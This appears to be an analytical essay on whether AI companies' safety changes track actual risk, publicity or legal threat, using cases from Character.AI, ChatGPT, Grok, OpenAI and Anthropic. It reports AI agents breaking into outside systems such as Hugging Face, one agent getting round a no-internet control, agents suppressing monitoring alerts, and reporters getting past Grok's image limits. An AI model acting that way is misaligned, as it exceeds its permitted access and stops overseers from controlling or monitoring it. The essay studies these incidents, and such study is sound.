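A company can revise its reasons for a safety change more easily than the date it made the change, so the timing can help show what prompted it. Suppose an employee warns managers about a danger in March, newspapers report it in June and a state sues in September. A fix in April points to actual risk, a fix in July to salience and a fix in October to enforceability. Real cases are seldom this clear, because the first major news story about a harm is often about a lawsuit, which makes salience and enforceability hard to separate.

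| Case | Early warning | First major coverage | First legal threat | Main changes | Did they last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and teenagers | March 2023, a death linked to another app | October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024, helpline notice; November 2025, no open-ended chat for under-18s | Stricter rules followed the first ones; later record unclear |
| ChatGPT and self-harm | Spring 2025, a flattering update | August 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025, parental controls | OpenAI still cited protections for children in October 2026, but states were suing |
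| Sexualized images from Grok | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026, limits on images | Reporters got round them in February |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Disputed | July 2026 | August 2026 | Late July, training pause; 18 August, new controls | Another escape on 20 September |
| Anthropic's test break-ins | July 2026, OpenAI's announcement | July 2026 | By October 2026 | Staff moves; outside evaluators in October | Too early to judge |
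| Anthropic's training delay | No single event | November 2026 | None aimed at the training run | November 2026, delay of at least six weeks | Decision due in January |

### Chatbots and young users

Character.AI's app let people talk to invented characters and was popular with teenagers. The danger was public knowledge by March 2023, when Belgian newspapers linked a man's suicide to weeks of conversation with a chatbot on a different app. A 14-year-old in Florida died in February 2024 after months of talking to one of Character.AI's characters, and his mother sued that October. The New York Times covered the lawsuit immediately. At about the same time, Character.AI announced its first changes, including a notice that pointed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide helpline.

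The coverage and the lawsuit came at the same time, so salience and enforceability explain this first response equally well. Actual risk explains it less well, because a helpline notice is easy to add and the company could have added it a year earlier.

Character.AI took another 13 months to make the more expensive change, which was to stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By the time it did so in November 2025, more families had sued, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. On 28 October, a group of senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company had almost certainly started planning the ban before the bill was introduced. Still, the legal danger had grown much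 more than the evidence about the hazard, which favours enforceability as the explanation. Salience remains possible, since every lawsuit brought more coverage.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and soon afterwards wrote that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. On 4 August it announced reminders to take breaks. On 26 August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and the New York Times again covered the case immediately. OpenAI said that day that it was planning parental controls, and it released them 34 days later, on 29 September.

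OpenAI added break reminders before the lawsuit, although newspapers were already writing about chatbots and delusions. It may already have been working on parental controls too, since 34 days is a short time to build a feature for hundreds of millions of users. The lawsuit probably at least brought the release forward. OpenAI didn't publish its estimates of how many users showed signs of distress until that October, so outsiders can't tell how much it had measured before it was sued.

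State officials also had unusual power over OpenAI that autumn. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) described how attorneys general continued to criticize chatbots, and quoted a California bill that called children's use of poorly protected companion chatbots a "reckless social experiment". OpenAI also needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to clear its corporate restructuring. Bonta did so in a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company may fear a regulator's refusal more than any fine, but the usual formula for the expected penalty doesn't include the risk of refusal.

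OpenAI still faced lawsuits after introducing parental controls. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI responded in October that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

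These suits are weak evidence that the 2025 changes failed, because a complaint filed in 2026 can concern much older conversations. Documents disclosed in the suits may be more useful. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. If dated memos support that claim, they would show how long the company knew about the danger before it acted.

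### Sexualized images made with Grok

In August 2025 xAI added an image and video tool to its chatbot, Grok, with a setting called "spicy". Within days The Verge reported that the tool had produced nude footage of Taylor Swift for a reporter who hadn't asked for nudity. Consumer groups asked US regulators to investigate, but xAI kept the setting.

Around the end of December, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

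Governments reacted within days. India demanded an explanation from X on 2 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California opened one the same week. On 16 January, California Attorney General Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing such images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The European Commission followed on 26 January.

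X restricted the image tool to paying customers on 9 January, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but gave those who wanted to misuse it a reason to subscribe. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The California letter came two days later, so it can't have caused that change, though the investigations might have.

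The August warning drew some coverage and no serious legal threat, and xAI changed little. In January, xAI faced worldwide coverage and pressure from several governments at once, and it acted within two weeks. That counts against actual risk as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether salience or enforceability mattered more. However, the harm had grown enormously by January, because Grok could now alter any photograph posted on X. A company guided by expected harm might have tolerated the August tool and still restricted the January one. But xAI created the larger danger itself, after a public warning about the smaller one, and a company that took the harm seriously would have tested for it before release.

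The restrictions were also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tried Grok in early February still got sexualized images of real people in most of their attempts, even after telling it that the people hadn't consented.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its tests were attacking Hugging Face, and announced the incident the next day. The central dispute in the case is whether OpenAI had been warned.

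Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes company officials as "caught unaware". According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

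OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents acted without permission on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, until late September, every incident the company had reported dated from 20 July or earlier. If staff knew about those incidents when they happened, OpenAI had repeated warnings and did too little until one incident became news. If staff found them only by searching old records, the problem was poor monitoring, and OpenAI could hardly have ranked a danger it hadn't noticed.

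#### The first pause and the second

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks from late July. On 18 August it announced new security and monitoring for its test environments. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework. A rewrite could tighten or loosen the company's promises, so it isn't by itself evidence of greater effort.

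The August measures were a response to the break-in and to tests indicating that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test results were new evidence about a hazard, and a company following actual risk should respond to them even if the Hugging Face break-in had received no press coverage. However, California can punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a result near a framework's top level also has legal consequences.

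The legal threats built up more slowly than the coverage. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026), and reports of California's investigation appeared by 6 September. The first training pause began before both, but only days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine companies, and lawyers could have predicted that US officials would get involved.

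A similar incident followed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a report five days later, admitted that its network controls had a gap, and paused the training of its most advanced models for a second time. One of its safety leads said OpenAI had also stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems.

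The second pause is better evidence than the first that OpenAI responds to actual risk. An agent asking a chatbot questions does little damage and is less newsworthy than an attack on another company. It was alarming because it was evidence that the August controls hadn't worked. Still, OpenAI was already under investigation, and the research group Transluce had said that week that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. A company worried about prosecutors or reporters would also have had good reason to pause.

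The changes after the break-in therefore didn't fade, unlike the extra cash firms held after a near miss with a hurricane. OpenAI was still working on the problem a month later, but its controls weren't good enough. Outsiders who check only whether a hazard persists could mistake an unsuccessful effort for an abandoned one.

#### California's lawsuit

California sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. The suit came too late to have caused the summer's changes, although the investigation behind it might have prompted some of the later ones. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public so seriously that they amount to a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change them and to give up any profits they produced. That last demand may matter most to a company weighing expected penalties, because fixed fines per violation don't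 rise with the money it makes by moving fast, whereas having to give up the profits removes the reason for taking the risk.

The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

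Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and some may advise their companies to publish less about such failures.

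### Anthropic's break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed its first such incident on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and had disclosed four by 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

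The nine-day gap suggests that OpenAI's trouble prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, or at least to speak sooner. Hoffman and Ocasio would predict this if outsiders saw the escape as a problem with AI agents in general. Checking would also have been sensible risk management, because a competitor's accident is evidence about one's own systems. But a company that expected exposure might have wanted to disclose the problem before someone else did, and the EU's power to impose fines began three days after the first disclosure.

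Anthropic's changes after the incidents are harder to date. In October it gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves committed scarce staff to safety, but Anthropic announced them together, months after the incidents, so we can't tell from their timing which event prompted them.

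California's suit names only OpenAI, although both companies' models had attacked outsiders. Researchers can therefore compare how much the two companies now spend on containing their agents. If they spend similar amounts, the lawsuit probably isn't the main reason. However, the AI Office has reportedly questioned both companies, so both face some threat of enforcement.

### A delay that no incident prompted

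On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment than it had at the time. No incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

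Taken at face value, Anthropic's delay is the only one of these six cases in which a company acted because it judged its own precautions inadequate. No law required it to wait, and it was not responding to a particular scandal. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, followed a specific failure, as Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

AI companies were under plenty of general pressure. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways of slowing AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned in September. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Center for AI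 Safety declared in a statement that month that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading on 19 November.

California had also just sued a competitor for developing dangerous models without enough safeguards, control of Congress was about to change, and calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei's essay included proposals for federal legislation, and a company that wants to influence a law has an interest in looking responsible. In the passage announcing the decision, Amodei called it recent but gave no date, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made it before or after the lawsuit, the protest and the critics' statement.

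#### What the delay cost and what it achieved

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime.

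Lifland was more positive about a second promise. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving later models. He estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

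The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since they are measuring different things. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay could erase half of that lead even though it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days. In judging the company's motives, how much it gives up matters more than how much it reduces the danger, because a firm can make a real sacrifice and still choose an ineffective safety measure.

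Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't act as if it had given up much. They may have expected the delay to please regulators and customers, or been reacting to something else, such as rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic can also use the idle chips to serve customers, since demand usually exceeds supply.

The staff moves are harder to dismiss as publicity, because moving an engineer from building models to securing them takes labor away from the company's main business. A reader who replied to StanislavKrym's post argued that critics had overlooked these moves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions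 in ways outsiders can't see.

So the timing is most consistent with actual risk or the founders' convictions. It can't exclude an attempt to get ahead of new laws, or salience, because months of criticism can influence managers without any single event. January will provide a better test. Anthropic's explanation will look stronger if it publishes the security and alignment standards it was waiting for, with evidence that it has met them, while the sceptics' explanation will look stronger if training resumes after exactly six weeks without that evidence.

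### Harms that never became a scandal

Five of these six cases began with a public embarrassment, and the sixth is known only because a chief executive announced it. A collection like this gives a distorted picture of how companies behave. For example, a company's products might have 20 dangerous flaws, five of which become scandals. If the company fixes four of those five and three of the other 15, a researcher who studies only scandals will conclude that it fixes 80% of its dangerous flaws, when it actually fixes 35% of them overall and 20% of those that didn't become scandals.

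The researcher in this example also couldn't tell whether publicity made a difference, because every case in the sample was publicized. To find out, someone would have to compare flaws that became scandals with similar flaws that stayed out of the news.

Case histories leave out nearly all the flaws that companies catch in testing and fix before release, because those flaws harm no one, lead to no lawsuits and usually get no press coverage. These fixes would be the best evidence that a company responds to actual risk, so omitting them also makes companies look more reactive than they are.

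Investment scams that use deepfakes are a partial exception, because officials have documented them although they never caused an uproar like the one over Grok. Scammers buy social media advertisements, often with a fake video of a celebrity, and persuade people to hand over their savings. Individual scams get into the news, and fraud is the largest group of recent entries in the AI Incident Database. But the coverage is scattered, and reporters tend to blame the scammer, not the company that sold the advertisement or the one that built the video tool.

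In 2025 Bonta wrote to Meta, urging it to deal with fraudulent investment advertisements or ban all investment advertisements. In April 2026 he was still warning Californians that such scams were widespread on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the California Attorney General's *Cybercrime & Technology* (2026). With Grok, he demanded an immediate halt within a week of opening an investigation. The cases aren't fully comparable, because sexual images of children are plainly illegal, whereas an investment advertisement has to be checked before anyone knows it is a fraud. Also, xAI's own software made the images, while Meta was selling space to criminals who may have used somebody else's AI. Even so, scam victims can lose everything they have, and Meta faced far weaker pressure than xAI did.

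In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements of every kind, not only those made with AI. According to Reuters, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion but was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. According to one document, Reuters reported, this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and managers had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Meta disputed that account, saying that the documents gave a selective view and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

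If Reuters read the documents correctly, this is the most direct evidence for enforceability in any of these cases, because it shows managers comparing a fine with the income from breaking the rules. But the evidence concerns an advertising business, and the researchers who build frontier models may think quite differently. It also became public only through a leak to reporters, and the harm was less obscure after that.

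California will soon have a better sample of AI safety incidents than any newspaper archive. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even if no one outside the company has noticed them, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary each year. Officials could compare the reported incidents that became news with those that didn't, and check which problems the companies fixed. The comparison would still miss incidents that a company failed to detect or chose to hide.
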